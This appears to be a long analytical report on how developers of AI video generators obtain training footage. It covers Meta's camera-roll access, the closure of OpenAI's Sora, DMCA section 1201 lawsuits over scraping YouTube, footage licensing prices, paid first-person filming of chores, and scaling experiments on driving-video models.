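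Meta said that camera-roll media "are not used to improve AI models in this test", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Facebook wants access to your camera roll for AI photo edits*. That statement covered only the test, and Meta would not tell The Verge whether the policy might change or what rights it would hold over the pictures. Meta's AI terms, as Hyperallergic notes, reserve a right to use personal information to "improve AIs and related technology". Google, by contrast, has said that it does not train generative models on personal data from Google Photos.

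The feature left testing in October 2025 and began to reach users in the United States and Canada. Meta then specified that it may train on camera-roll material only if the user edits it with Meta's AI tools or shares it, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* (2025). A user who ignores every suggestion should therefore stay out of the training data. But the feature's purpose is to get people to edit and share, and each time they accept a suggestion, Meta can train on more of their private material.

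Sources disagree about whether cloud processing is on by default. Meta calls the feature opt-in, but *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?*, a guide from the public advisory service N.C. Cooperative Extension, says it is on for all users of the updated app. BGR's *Meta Wants Facebook AI To View All The Photos* mentions people who found that Facebook might be scanning their photos without their knowledge. Some of them may have tapped "Allow" and forgotten, though this is a guess. The VPN company ExpressVPN explains that owners can also limit Facebook to selected photos and videos through the phone itself, which is a firmer way to refuse because it works whatever Meta's default is.

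The camera roll is an unusual case because Meta can already copy private material from the phones of people who turn the feature on. Unshared pictures stay out of its models because of a promise that Meta could change, not because they are technically difficult or expensive to collect. However, nearly all the reporting is about photographs, and none of it shows that private clips from camera rolls have been used to train a video generator.

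### Does owning a platform decide who leads?

Google can draw on billions of hours of video under a licence it already holds, and the supply grows every day. Companies without a platform may be unable to keep up. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI, which had nothing like YouTube, announced that it would close Sora, its video generator and the app built around it. The closure is consistent with the view that platform ownership is decisive.

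OpenAI gave another reason for shutting down Sora. It told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that demand for computation was growing and that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world, to advance robotics. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company also mentioned trade-offs between products with high computing costs. A company has little reason to admit that it lacks data, so OpenAI's explanation shouldn't settle the matter, but outside reporting supports it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of processing power at all the leading AI companies, and Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, lists too much computation, too much competition and sceptical investors as reasons.

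*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the most detailed figures. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Its daily users peaked at about a million and then fell to less than half that, so the loss came to more than $2 a day for each remaining user. Before announcing the shutdown, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model, but the company decided against it because of the cost. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* repeats a much higher estimate of $15 million a day in spending. That spending and a $1 million loss could both be right only if Sora earned about $14 million a day, which is very hard to believe of an app with so few users.

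A lack of footage could still have contributed, since a weaker model attracts fewer paying customers, which makes the chips it uses harder to justify. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* says that Sora was never the best video generator available, whereas DeepLearning.AI calls it "once state-of-the-art". Even if TechFinitive is right, OpenAI had built a model good enough to take its app to the top of the iPhone App Store without owning a video platform. OpenAI then chose to work on simulating the world for robots, which presumably also needs a great deal of video. That choice also counts against the data explanation, because a company that had stopped for lack of footage would be unlikely to make it.

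Owning YouTube did not free Google from the shortage of chips. When OpenAI limited free Sora users to six videos a day in late 2025, Google put similar limits on its image generator, Nano Banana Pro. These limits concern the cost of running a model rather than training one, and neither they nor Sora's closure show how much YouTube's videos would have improved Sora. A platform clearly does give its owner cheap footage. Google pays no fee for most uploads and needs no further agreement from the uploader, while a competitor has to persuade creators, buy footage, film it or copy it at some legal risk. That saving would be decisive if footage were the main expense in making and running a video generator, but Sora's main expense seems to have been computation.

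## Technical barriers and lawsuits against copying by outsiders

YouTube lets anyone watch a public video but tries to keep outsiders from downloading videos in bulk. Creators and record companies accuse many AI developers of bulk downloading. By May 2026, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026), plaintiffs had filed more than twenty American lawsuits over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. The outcomes will affect whether a developer that doesn't own a platform can train on platform-hosted video without permission.

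### How YouTube guards its files

In a case that record companies brought against the music generator Suno, the federal judge Saylor (2026) explains in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* that each YouTube video has two addresses. The visible one opens a page with YouTube's player. The hidden one leads to the file that the player plays, and YouTube scrambles that address with a formula that changes periodically, known as a rolling cipher.

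Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, and two golf channels have sued several AI developers. *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), a brief in the case against OpenAI, lists four more barriers. YouTube slows down or blocks computers that send too many automated requests. It issues file addresses that work only briefly and only for one viewing session. When activity looks suspicious, it shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. It also checks for a code showing that a request comes from an approved player. Viewers rarely notice these barriers because the player handles most of them automatically. Even paying subscribers can save a video only inside YouTube's app, where the copy eventually stops working unless they reconnect.

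These descriptions come from plaintiffs, and no court has yet tested them against evidence of how YouTube works. But the limits on automated requests, which the Amherst group blames partly on AI scraping, do obstruct that group's own public-interest research into what YouTube contains. This is presumably because its requests look much like a scraper's.

Using public research datasets does not avoid the barriers. According to Ted Entertainment, well-known collections such as HowTo100M and Panda-70M contain lists of YouTube addresses and timestamps rather than video. A developer still has to download every clip from YouTube.

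The barriers don't seem to have kept determined companies out. Suno told the record companies in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source software. The creators suing Nvidia rely on leaked documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025), 404 Media described the documents as showing the company scraping "a human lifetime" of video a day. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 700,000 hours, close to what YouTube's users upload in a day at 500 hours a minute. If these accounts are right, the companies were able to get the material without permission.

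### Controlling access and controlling copying

Most of the suits rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. The section protects digital locks on copyrighted works and treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control, such as a password on a subscription site, determines whether someone can get to a work. A copy control hinders people from copying a work they can already get to.

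| Kind of lock | Getting around it | Supplying tools for getting around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Copy control | Not prohibited by section 1201 | Prohibited |

The YouTube cases depend on whether the rolling cipher controls access to videos or only copying. If it controls access, a developer who got around it to download a video broke the law by doing so, whatever happened to the file afterwards. If it only controls copying, the claim fails, and the creator has to sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

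An infringement suit would be much harder for most YouTubers, because they must have registered their copyright and few are likely to register every video they upload. *DMCA anti-circumvention*, a page on the AI copyright lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that a section 1201 claim needs no registration and has its own statutory damages, sums set by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving a particular loss.

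An anti-circumvention claim also suits plaintiffs who can't show that anyone distributed their work or cost them money. But in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) argue that unauthorised access with no further consequence may be too abstract to count as the concrete injury that American federal courts require.

### DVDs and printers

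Under the statute, a lock controls access if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Congress wrote this before YouTube existed, so judges have had to reason from older technology.

Film studios encrypt their DVDs and give the keys only to makers of licensed players. A company called VidAngel decrypted discs with other software and argued that the encryption couldn't be an access control, since the company could have used a licensed player. In 2017 a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that permission to view a disc on a licensed player did not include permission to decrypt it with other software.

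In 2004, an appeals court rejected a similar argument from the printer maker Lexmark. Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check on each toner cartridge, which the company said controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory without passing the check. The court reasoned that the check did not control access, just as a lock on the back door does not control access to a house with no lock on the front.

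YouTube is like a DVD if its player has to unscramble the hidden address every time it shows a video, but like Lexmark's printer if the file can easily be reached another way. Saylor thought the DVD comparison fitted the record companies' account better, because they described YouTube's player as the only authorised way to reach the file.

An older ruling could still help developers. A court found that a company had not circumvented a website's password protection by entering with someone else's password, because the protection had worked as intended and the company lacked only permission to use the password. Software that downloads from YouTube might likewise use YouTube's own process without permission, or it might bypass that process. Saylor wrote that it could also do something in between, and that he needed evidence to decide.

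### The rulings of 2026

All the rulings so far concern whether a claim is plausible enough to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so a developer can lose a motion to dismiss and still win the case.

The first ruling of the year came on 23 January in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a California suit against an individual rather than an AI company. According to Ted Entertainment, the court held that restricting access to downloadable files is enough for this part of a section 1201 claim. It also held that a plaintiff doesn't have to name the software the defendant used or the date of the copying. The second holding matters in suits against AI companies because they seldom disclose either.

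On 15 April Hellerstein, a New York judge, considered a suit by Sony and other record companies against Uncharted Labs, which runs the music generator Udio. Udio argued that the rolling cipher was a copy control. The record companies replied that one measure can control both access and copying. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) found that the complaint did not explain the system well enough to settle the question. He let the claim proceed and said Udio could raise the argument again once there was evidence. In Massachusetts, Saylor reached a similar result in the Suno case on 18 August.

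A ruling about models that make video came the next day. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that Judge Andre Birotte refused to dismiss the creators' suit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. According to Ted Entertainment, which defeated Snap's motion, Birotte accepted all five of YouTube's alleged measures as plausible access controls. He called the barriers "modest" but said they were still barriers, even if an ordinary viewer never notices them.

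ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost its motion on 2 October. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections. The ruling is more guarded than the Snap ruling and leaves open whether every measure on the list will count. A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg let the creators proceed against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). A New York judge has also refused to dismiss a suit against the video-generation company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

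Other creators will probably at least get past this stage, since so many rulings have gone the same way. The rulings are weaker evidence about who will eventually win, because none of these judges decided the merits, and both Hellerstein and Saylor said the answer depends on technical facts that nobody has yet established in court.

### The argument that the videos are public

The defendants mainly argue that there is no access left to control, because anyone can watch these videos without paying or logging in. Amazon's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that the claim fails because the creators concede their videos are public. OpenAI adds that section 1201 protects access to a "work", not to a particular file containing it. Someone who can watch a whole film surely has access to it in the everyday sense, and YouTube withholds only a copy.

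In 2017, a California court held in *Hattler v. Ashton* that the ban should not cover technologies that permit access to a work but restrict copying, as Chambers explains. Apple likewise says the creators have sued under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

Ted Entertainment answers that permission to stream a video through YouTube's player does not include permission to take the file behind it. Suno tried to distinguish DVDs, whose encryption shuts out people without a licensed player, from YouTube, which supplies its player to everyone. Saylor replied that DVD encryption would still be an access control even if the studios included a free player with every disc. I find that persuasive as far as it goes, but almost any technical step in showing a video could then count as an access control, which would leave little for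 the separate category of copy controls.

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumvention for ignoring its robots.txt files, but Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. The lawyer Barry Sookman quotes the judge comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis then alleged that reputable crawlers obey such files by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to ignore them. Stein rejected this claim too, three days after his first ruling, because the file has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to respect it.

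The robots.txt ruling is consistent with the YouTube rulings because a scrambled address is a technical barrier, while a robots.txt file is only a request. Together, the rulings give website owners a reason to replace requests with barriers. A large platform can afford to build them, but someone who hosts a few hundred clips on a personal site may have only a robots.txt file, and so no claim under section 1201.

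### Suits and appeals still undecided

The case against OpenAI, which concerns Sora, is due for a hearing on 17 December 2026. OpenAI argues, among other things, that the creators haven't shown that YouTube's barriers were in place when it obtained their videos, and that it never encountered a CAPTCHA while retrieving them. The closure of Sora does not end the suit, because the claim is about how OpenAI got the footage.

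The creators sued Amazon, OpenAI and Apple on 3 April 2026, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon called the suit "entirely speculative" because the creators had not tied its video model, Nova Reel, to particular datasets. The creators revised their complaint, and Amazon moved to dismiss it again on 28 July. Nvidia's motion to dismiss has been before a California court since February (NVIDIA, *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled yet on Amazon's or Nvidia's motion, or in the creators' section 1201 suits against Meta.

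Amazon's complaint about speculation has some merit. Suno admitted to downloading from YouTube, whereas the case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's statement that it trained Sora on "industry-standard" datasets and web crawls, from which the creators infer that it used four well-known lists of YouTube clips. But OpenAI has declined to name its sources, so the creators could hardly be more specific without a court order.

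An appeals court may settle part of the question before any of these cases reaches trial. Yout, a service for saving YouTube streams, asked a Connecticut court in 2020 to declare the service lawful, after the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had Google remove many of its search listings. Yout lost in 2022 and appealed, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the software-hosting company GitHub (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). The lower court relied partly on the absence of a download button on YouTube's page. Yout's supporters object that a missing button isn't a technological measure, which seems right.

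The appeal was still pending in spring 2026. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* describes the main issue as whether the rolling cipher qualifies under section 1201 and whether Yout circumvents it. A decision would bind the New York judges in the Udio and Runway cases, but not those in California, Washington or Massachusetts, where most of the other cases are. The law could therefore differ between regions for years.

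### Fair use and the source of the files

AI companies usually defend training on copyrighted work as fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Fair use might not protect a company that obtained its copies unlawfully.

The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with book authors, in which a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The case settled for $1.5 billion (Contreras, 2026). Meta won another case on fair use that month, but the judge attributed the result to thin evidence and thought that training on copyrighted work would be unlawful "in most cases". Both cases concerned text, but one about films is now under way. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, Lee (2026) allowed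 two owners of adult films to pursue Meta for allegedly downloading their work through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train AI models.

Section 1201 could separate the legality of acquiring data from the legality of training on it even more sharply. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* notes that courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. If it must, a developer whose training is fair use has a good defence; otherwise, the developer can win on fair use and still owe damages for getting past the barrier. Ted Entertainment takes the view that no connection is needed, pointing out that Congress created specific exemptions, and a process for adding more every three years, instead of a general right to circumvent barriers for fair use.

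### Who gains if outsiders can't copy

A ban on outside copying would benefit Google most, because it would raise its rivals' costs without affecting its own supply. The legal scholar Tushnet told the US Senate that section 1201 mostly serves to suppress competition rather than to prevent infringement. Tushnet was discussing the law in general, but the criticism fits this case well.

Platforms have begun to sue scrapers themselves. Google sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, and a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 while allowing Google to refile. Masnick and Dark Helmet, in *dmca 1201*, call such cases attempts to put a toll booth on the open web, and note that Google built its own business on scraping. Reddit did better in a similar suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found it plausible that scraping had cost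 Reddit money, because Perplexity no longer had a reason to buy a licence. Reddit's users hold the copyright in most of its posts, yet the licence fees go to Reddit. A video platform that sold access to its archive could likewise collect fees for videos its users own.

Creators would also benefit, because they could win damages for past copying, and developers that can't take their videos would have a reason to pay for them. Creators who kept their original recordings can supply them directly, without involving YouTube. But this helps a channel with a thousand hours of golf lessons more than someone who has uploaded three holiday clips, because no AI company will bother to negotiate for so little video. Google would be the only company able to train on many of those small uploads.

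Start-ups and universities would probably lose the most, because they can't afford large licences or long lawsuits. Companies that scraped early might keep an advantage over them even after losing in court, because paying damages doesn't remove what a model has learned.

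## Buying and commissioning private footage

A developer that can't train on YouTube's videos, or doesn't want to risk a lawsuit by copying them, can pay for footage instead. Some companies license archives and recordings that never went online. Others buy records that people or businesses already hold, or pay people to film something new. An hour of video costs from about $2 to $7,500, depending on who supplies it and whether the figure is a wage, a sale price or an advertised rate.

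### Archives and unused recordings

Large media libraries were among the first sellers. In the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple signed agreements with the stock-image company Shutterstock, according to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024). The deals covered hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files and were initially worth $25 million to $50 million each. CuriosityStream, a documentary service, nearly lost its Nasdaq listing after its revenue fell 27 per cent in 2023. It has since recovered by licensing its films, according to The Information's *A Video Subscription Site Gets a New Life From Licensing Videos*.

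Individual creators also sell footage, including footage they never published. Some shoot hundreds of hours a year and post only part of it. Bloomberg's *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (January 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, the video-model company Moonvalley and others were paying hundreds of creators $1 to $4 a minute for such material. Most of it sold for $1 to $2 a minute, while drone shots, 3D animation and high-resolution 4K video cost more. Middlemen such as Troveo and Calliope Networks gather footage from many creators and license it in bulk, so an AI company doesn't have to negotiate with each creator separately.

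Most of the contracts, according to Bloomberg, prohibit the buyer from making a digital replica of the creator, imitating exact scenes or using the footage in a way that harms the creator's reputation. The length of the licence has been harder to agree on. AI companies first asked for permanent rights, but the data broker Protege has obtained licences that expire, as Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI* explains. Under these licences, the developer can use the files only during a set training period, but any model trained in that period keeps what it learned. The owner can therefore charge again when a developer wants the footage for a new model, but can't have it removed from models already trained.

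Protege normally collects a flat fee upfront. In one deal, however, the owner's earnings depend on an algorithm's estimate of how much the footage contributes to a model's output. This is a step towards the attribution that Trask and Strahm want, but it doesn't let the owner decide which outputs the footage may support.

Published prices vary widely. Defined.ai, a data company that supplies Google, Meta and others, told Reuters in 2024 that buyers generally paid $100 to $300 an hour for longer films. The licensing company RHEI was offering creators up to $100,000 per 1,000 hours, according to Tubefilter (2025). The singer Peter Hollens earned $33,000 in a year from licensing 1,000 hours of old videos through Troveo, according to Jones's *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators* (2025). Sinima, a video-hosting platform that left its trial phase in autumn 2026, has far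 higher rates. Its rate card values footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, of which the creator keeps 85 per cent ($3,400 to $6,375), according to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026).

| Footage and date of the price | Price per hour | Cost of a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longer films, April 2024 | $100 to $300 | $100 million to $300 million |
| Creators' unpublished video, January 2025 | $60 to $240 | $60 million to $240 million |
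| RHEI's offer to creators, January 2025 | up to $100 | up to $100 million |
| Hollens's old videos, October 2025 | about $33 | about $33 million |
| Sinima's rate card, October 2026 | $4,000 to $7,500 | $4 billion to $7.5 billion |

Hollens's $33 is what the creator receives, so the buyer presumably pays more. Even so, Sinima's lowest price, $4,000, is about 17 times the highest price for unpublished video in 2025. Part of the gap is probably because Sinima's figure is an advertised rate, with no reported sales. If developers regularly paid that much, few creators would accept $33.

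The two prices may also be for different goods. Sinima's footage comes with a digital fingerprint, a certificate of ownership and a record of consent, which a company facing copyright suits might value. At Sinima's rates, 50 hours of a particular kind of shot would cost a developer $200,000 to $375,000, but buying a million hours would be impractical. Bulk buyers seem to pay mainly for length, and Hollens says the worst takes earn as much as the best.

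At the 2025 prices, a million hours would cost as much as two to eight months of Sora's reported losses. A large AI company can afford that, but a small developer can't. The whole *Summer-22B* project cost about $300,000, which would have bought 5,000 hours at $1 a minute. The clips used to train the model, at most 420,000 hours, would have cost up to $25 million at the same price.

It is less certain that a million hours of this material is for sale. Troveo had paid creators just over $5 million by January 2025. At Hollens's rate, that would pay for about 150,000 hours, and the amount of unique footage could be much smaller because creators can sell the same video to several companies. By October 2025, a handful of creators had each received more than $1 million from Troveo. Hollens would have to sell the whole 1,400-hour archive more than twenty times to earn that much, so those creators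 must have had far larger archives, better rates or many buyers.

Some buyers want particular content rather than more hours. Media and the Machine's *The 12 Oddly Specific Things Big AI Is Paying For* lists requests for 10,000 clips of white wedding balloons, for milk spilling across a table and for objects on scales that show their weight. Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter, thinks the market is moving from bulk content to precision. This is doubtful, since the list also includes one request for 200,000 hours of household chores and another for 300,000 hours of faces. But the narrow requests suggest that a company with plenty of video can still lack footage of the events it wants a model to learn.

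### Personal records and work files

The owner of an old photo site may hold more private pictures than any creator. In 2024 Photobucket, which had 70 million users at its peak in the early 2000s, was negotiating to license 13 billion photos and videos to AI companies. Its chief executive, Ted Leonard, told Reuters that the prices discussed were 5 cents to $1 a photo and more than $1 a video. One prospective buyer wanted over a billion videos, more than Photobucket had.

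Leonard based the right to sell on terms of service that Photobucket updated in October 2023, long after most of its users had left. The update gave the company an "unrestricted right" to sell uploads for AI training. Daniela Braga, who runs Defined.ai, told Reuters that buying from platforms like this would be "very risky", because a model might produce something resembling a person who never agreed. She preferred to buy social media photos from the influencers who made them.

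People can also try to sell their own records. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a marketplace whose users install a tracker on their phones, choose which activities it records and set a price. They can refuse particular buyers. The article's examples of the data Verb collects are shopping habits and social media use, not home videos. Axios also notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data struggled to catch on.

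Businesses have found buyers more easily. Demand for companies' internal chats, emails, code histories and recordings of video meetings rose sharply in 2026, according to Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026), which summarises interviews by The Information with about 20 founders, brokers and advisers. Protege's total sales rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. Developers use this material to train agents, AI systems that carry out office tasks such as checking invoices. The agents practise by trial and error in simulated workplaces built from the material, known as "RL gyms" after reinforcement learning.

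Failed companies are likely sellers of their internal data because they have little else left to sell. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, has a tool for selling their Slack messages, emails and code. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. That implies an average of little more than $10,000 a deal, though Gizmodo mentions payments of up to $100,000. Healthy companies get offers too. After the start-up Wormly agreed to be bought by the software company HubSpot, it received four offers of up to $300,000, and its chief executive turned them all down.

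In the largest known sale of this kind, Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026, agreed to sell its internal data to Google for $10 million. The data included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, employment contracts, time cards and payroll records, according to *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026). *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) adds booking and frequent-flyer information. Even if the other records were worth nothing, Google would be paying less than two cents per email or Teams message.

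Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* that the sale agreement said Google was not seeking personal data, but discussed only customers' privacy, not the staff's. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that supported the flight attendants' union in opposing the sale. The union objected in August, and in October 121 members of Congress warned that removing names does not necessarily make such records anonymous.

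Google then accepted new conditions, which Smalley (2026) describes in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*. It will not receive health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, or identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must check that the remaining data no longer identifies people, and Google may not try to identify them again. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale eight days later.

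Little of this material would directly help train a video generator, although the trade includes meeting recordings and, according to Financial News, millions of hours of software demonstrations. Company video could still be sold on the same terms, because the employer decides whether to sell it even though employees appear in it. Spirit's flight attendants obtained better conditions because they had a union and a judge had to approve the deal, but most employees of a failed start-up have neither a union nor a court hearing at which to object.

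### Paying people to film themselves

Robot developers need first-person video of hands at work, and the web has little of it, so an industry has grown up to record it. Micro1, a Californian company, has about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries who send it more than 160,000 hours of footage a month, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. The company sends them a head mount, tells them how to film and suggests chores to record, from cooking to looking after pets. Contractors must alternate between tasks and submit at least ten hours a week.

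At that rate, Micro1 collects as much video in seven months as all 104 public datasets in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit contain. Arian Sadeghi, who runs its robotics data business, says that robots will probably need "billions of hours". Collecting one billion hours would take the company's current workforce more than 500 years. Micro1 sells this footage, so Sadeghi has an interest in a high estimate.

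Yang puts hourly pay at $5 to $20, depending on the region, but a woman in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes gets 250 rupees an hour, just over $2, according to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026). At Yang's rates, a million hours would cost $5 million to $20 million in wages. But Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the Indian data company Objectways, finds only about half of the submitted footage usable. If Objectways is typical and contractors are paid for everything they submit, a usable hour costs $10 to $40 in wages. Media and the Machine gives the same range as the going rate for chore videos, which would leave the companies that collect them nothing for equipment, checking or profit. So these companies either pay wages towards the lower end or don't pay for rejected video.

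The price of footage depends partly on where it is filmed. Most of Objectways' customers are American, and some will pay more for video from American homes, where a worker can cost three times as much as one in India or Vietnam. Hundreds of people in Los Angeles film their chores with cameras on their heads and wrists (PetaPixel, *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI*, 2026). In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear head cameras while they work and offers similar jobs in rented Airbnbs (Kava, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, 2026).

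Objectways has built its own set, a floor fitted out like a three-bedroom house where employees chop onions and fold towels. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a man there using a pair of robot claws to screw bottle lids on and off, an action the company's staff repeat about 100 times. Each recording is new, but another repetition in the same room adds less variety than a recording made in a different kitchen.

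Workers vary greatly in how much they know about the purpose of the footage. The woman in Chennai knows that she is training robots and says she may get one herself. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in the Indian city of Karur, had worn a camera three times before NPR told her what it was for. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. NPR reports that many other workers also appear to record themselves without being told why.

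Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for working six days a week from about nine to six, which is less than 40 cents an hour including breaks. If the factory pays nothing extra for wearing the camera, its workers' footage is far cheaper than anything a contractor films at home. Unlike a contractor, who can stop filming, a factory worker may not feel able to refuse a camera from her employer, so the number of people wearing one is poor evidence of how many are willing.

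### Smart glasses and home cameras

Micro1 also sends contractors Ray-Ban camera glasses, according to Sacra's *Micro1 ships Ray-Ban kits for robotics*. The contractors know they are recording for a data company, but someone who buys the same glasses in a shop may not expect a company to train on their pictures. Meta, which makes the glasses with Ray-Ban's owner, confirmed in 2024 that it may train on any image a wearer in the United States or Canada asks its AI assistant to analyse. It does not train on pictures the wearer takes without involving the assistant, much as with Facebook's camera-roll feature.

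People who buy camera glasses may also not expect strangers to watch their recordings. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contract workers in Kenya who label recordings from Meta's glasses had seen people undressing and using the toilet. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of giving employees and contractors access to customers' private videos and training algorithms on them without proper consent.

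Even people who explicitly agree to share footage can't be sure who will see it. MIT Technology Review found in 2022 that pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in online groups used by the gig workers who labelled them. iRobot replied that the robots had gone only to employees and paid volunteers, who had agreed in writing to send it video. They had presumably not agreed to have the pictures shared online.

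None of these reports shows that anyone trained a video generator on the footage. But price isn't the obstacle, because the companies can collect private video, as with camera rolls, at almost no extra cost.

### Price, willingness or law?

Creators' willingness to let AI companies train on their videos depends heavily on what they are offered. The talent manager Reed Duchscher discussed YouTube's third-party training setting, which guarantees no payment, with roughly 50 creators and managers, and none were interested. Yet he has negotiated about five deals through Troveo, each worth tens of thousands of dollars. Some people refuse at any likely price. Miranda Webster, who makes hiking videos, told Jones that money would not be worth the possible fallout. One animator hears from AI companies at least once a week, which suggests buyers still want more footage than creators have offered.

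None of the brokers described here seems to buy video from ordinary households on any scale. At $1 a minute, ten hours of family clips would earn $600, which many households would probably accept. But a buyer would have to check who made each clip, remove shaky and duplicate ones, and deal with the rights of every relative and passer-by who appears. That work costs nearly as much for ten hours as for a thousand, so it would probably use up the value of a small collection. Legal risk and handling costs are likely to be bigger obstacles to buying this footage than the price or the owners' reluctance.

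New recordings avoid much of that difficulty. At Yang's rates, the same family would earn $50 to $200 for filming ten hours of cooking, and everyone in the kitchen could sign a consent form before the camera starts. Commissioned video is therefore cheaper than most archive footage and, if the company does ask for consent, legally safer. Commissioning works for cooking and folding laundry, which people can do on request, but much less well for a child's first steps or a storm in the garden.

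## What more footage does for video generators

Experiments so far suggest that whether a million hours of licensed or commissioned video is worth the money depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Extra hours add little when the test scenes resemble the training footage, but more varied footage can make a very large difference when the scenes combine familiar things in new ways.

### Bigger models and longer training

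Besnier and colleagues at valeo.ai, a Paris laboratory, looked for the best way to use a fixed 5,500 hours of driving video. They trained models of eleven sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, in more than 200 runs. They then predicted the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model before training it.

For models that had each processed 10 million samples, the results fit the formula

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125)

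The formula matches the measured losses only if N is in millions of parameters, so N is 9,000 for the largest model. Raising 9,000 to the power −0.2125 gives about 0.144. Multiplying that by 0.1041 gives 0.015, and adding the floor gives a predicted loss of about 0.0745. The team's main prediction, 0.0753, came from another formula based on computation. The finished model's loss was 0.0781.

The prediction was only 3.6 per cent off, but that figure understates the shortfall. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, and the team expected the largest model to improve on that by 0.0075. It improved by 0.0047, a little under two-thirds as much. The team blames unstable training, which forced them to reduce the size of each adjustment to the network partway through. The largest model's videos still looked clearly better. In five-second test videos, the 1.1-billion-parameter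 model's scenes broke down after about 2.5 seconds, while the 9-billion-parameter model's stayed coherent to the end.

The team also fitted a curve for training exposure at each model size. The exponent averaged 0.74 and showed no trend as the models grew, so each doubling of exposure closes about 40 per cent of the remaining gap to a model's floor. Doubling the parameters closes only 14 per cent of the corresponding gap. Besnier and colleagues conclude that longer training is the most effective way to improve a model of fixed size.

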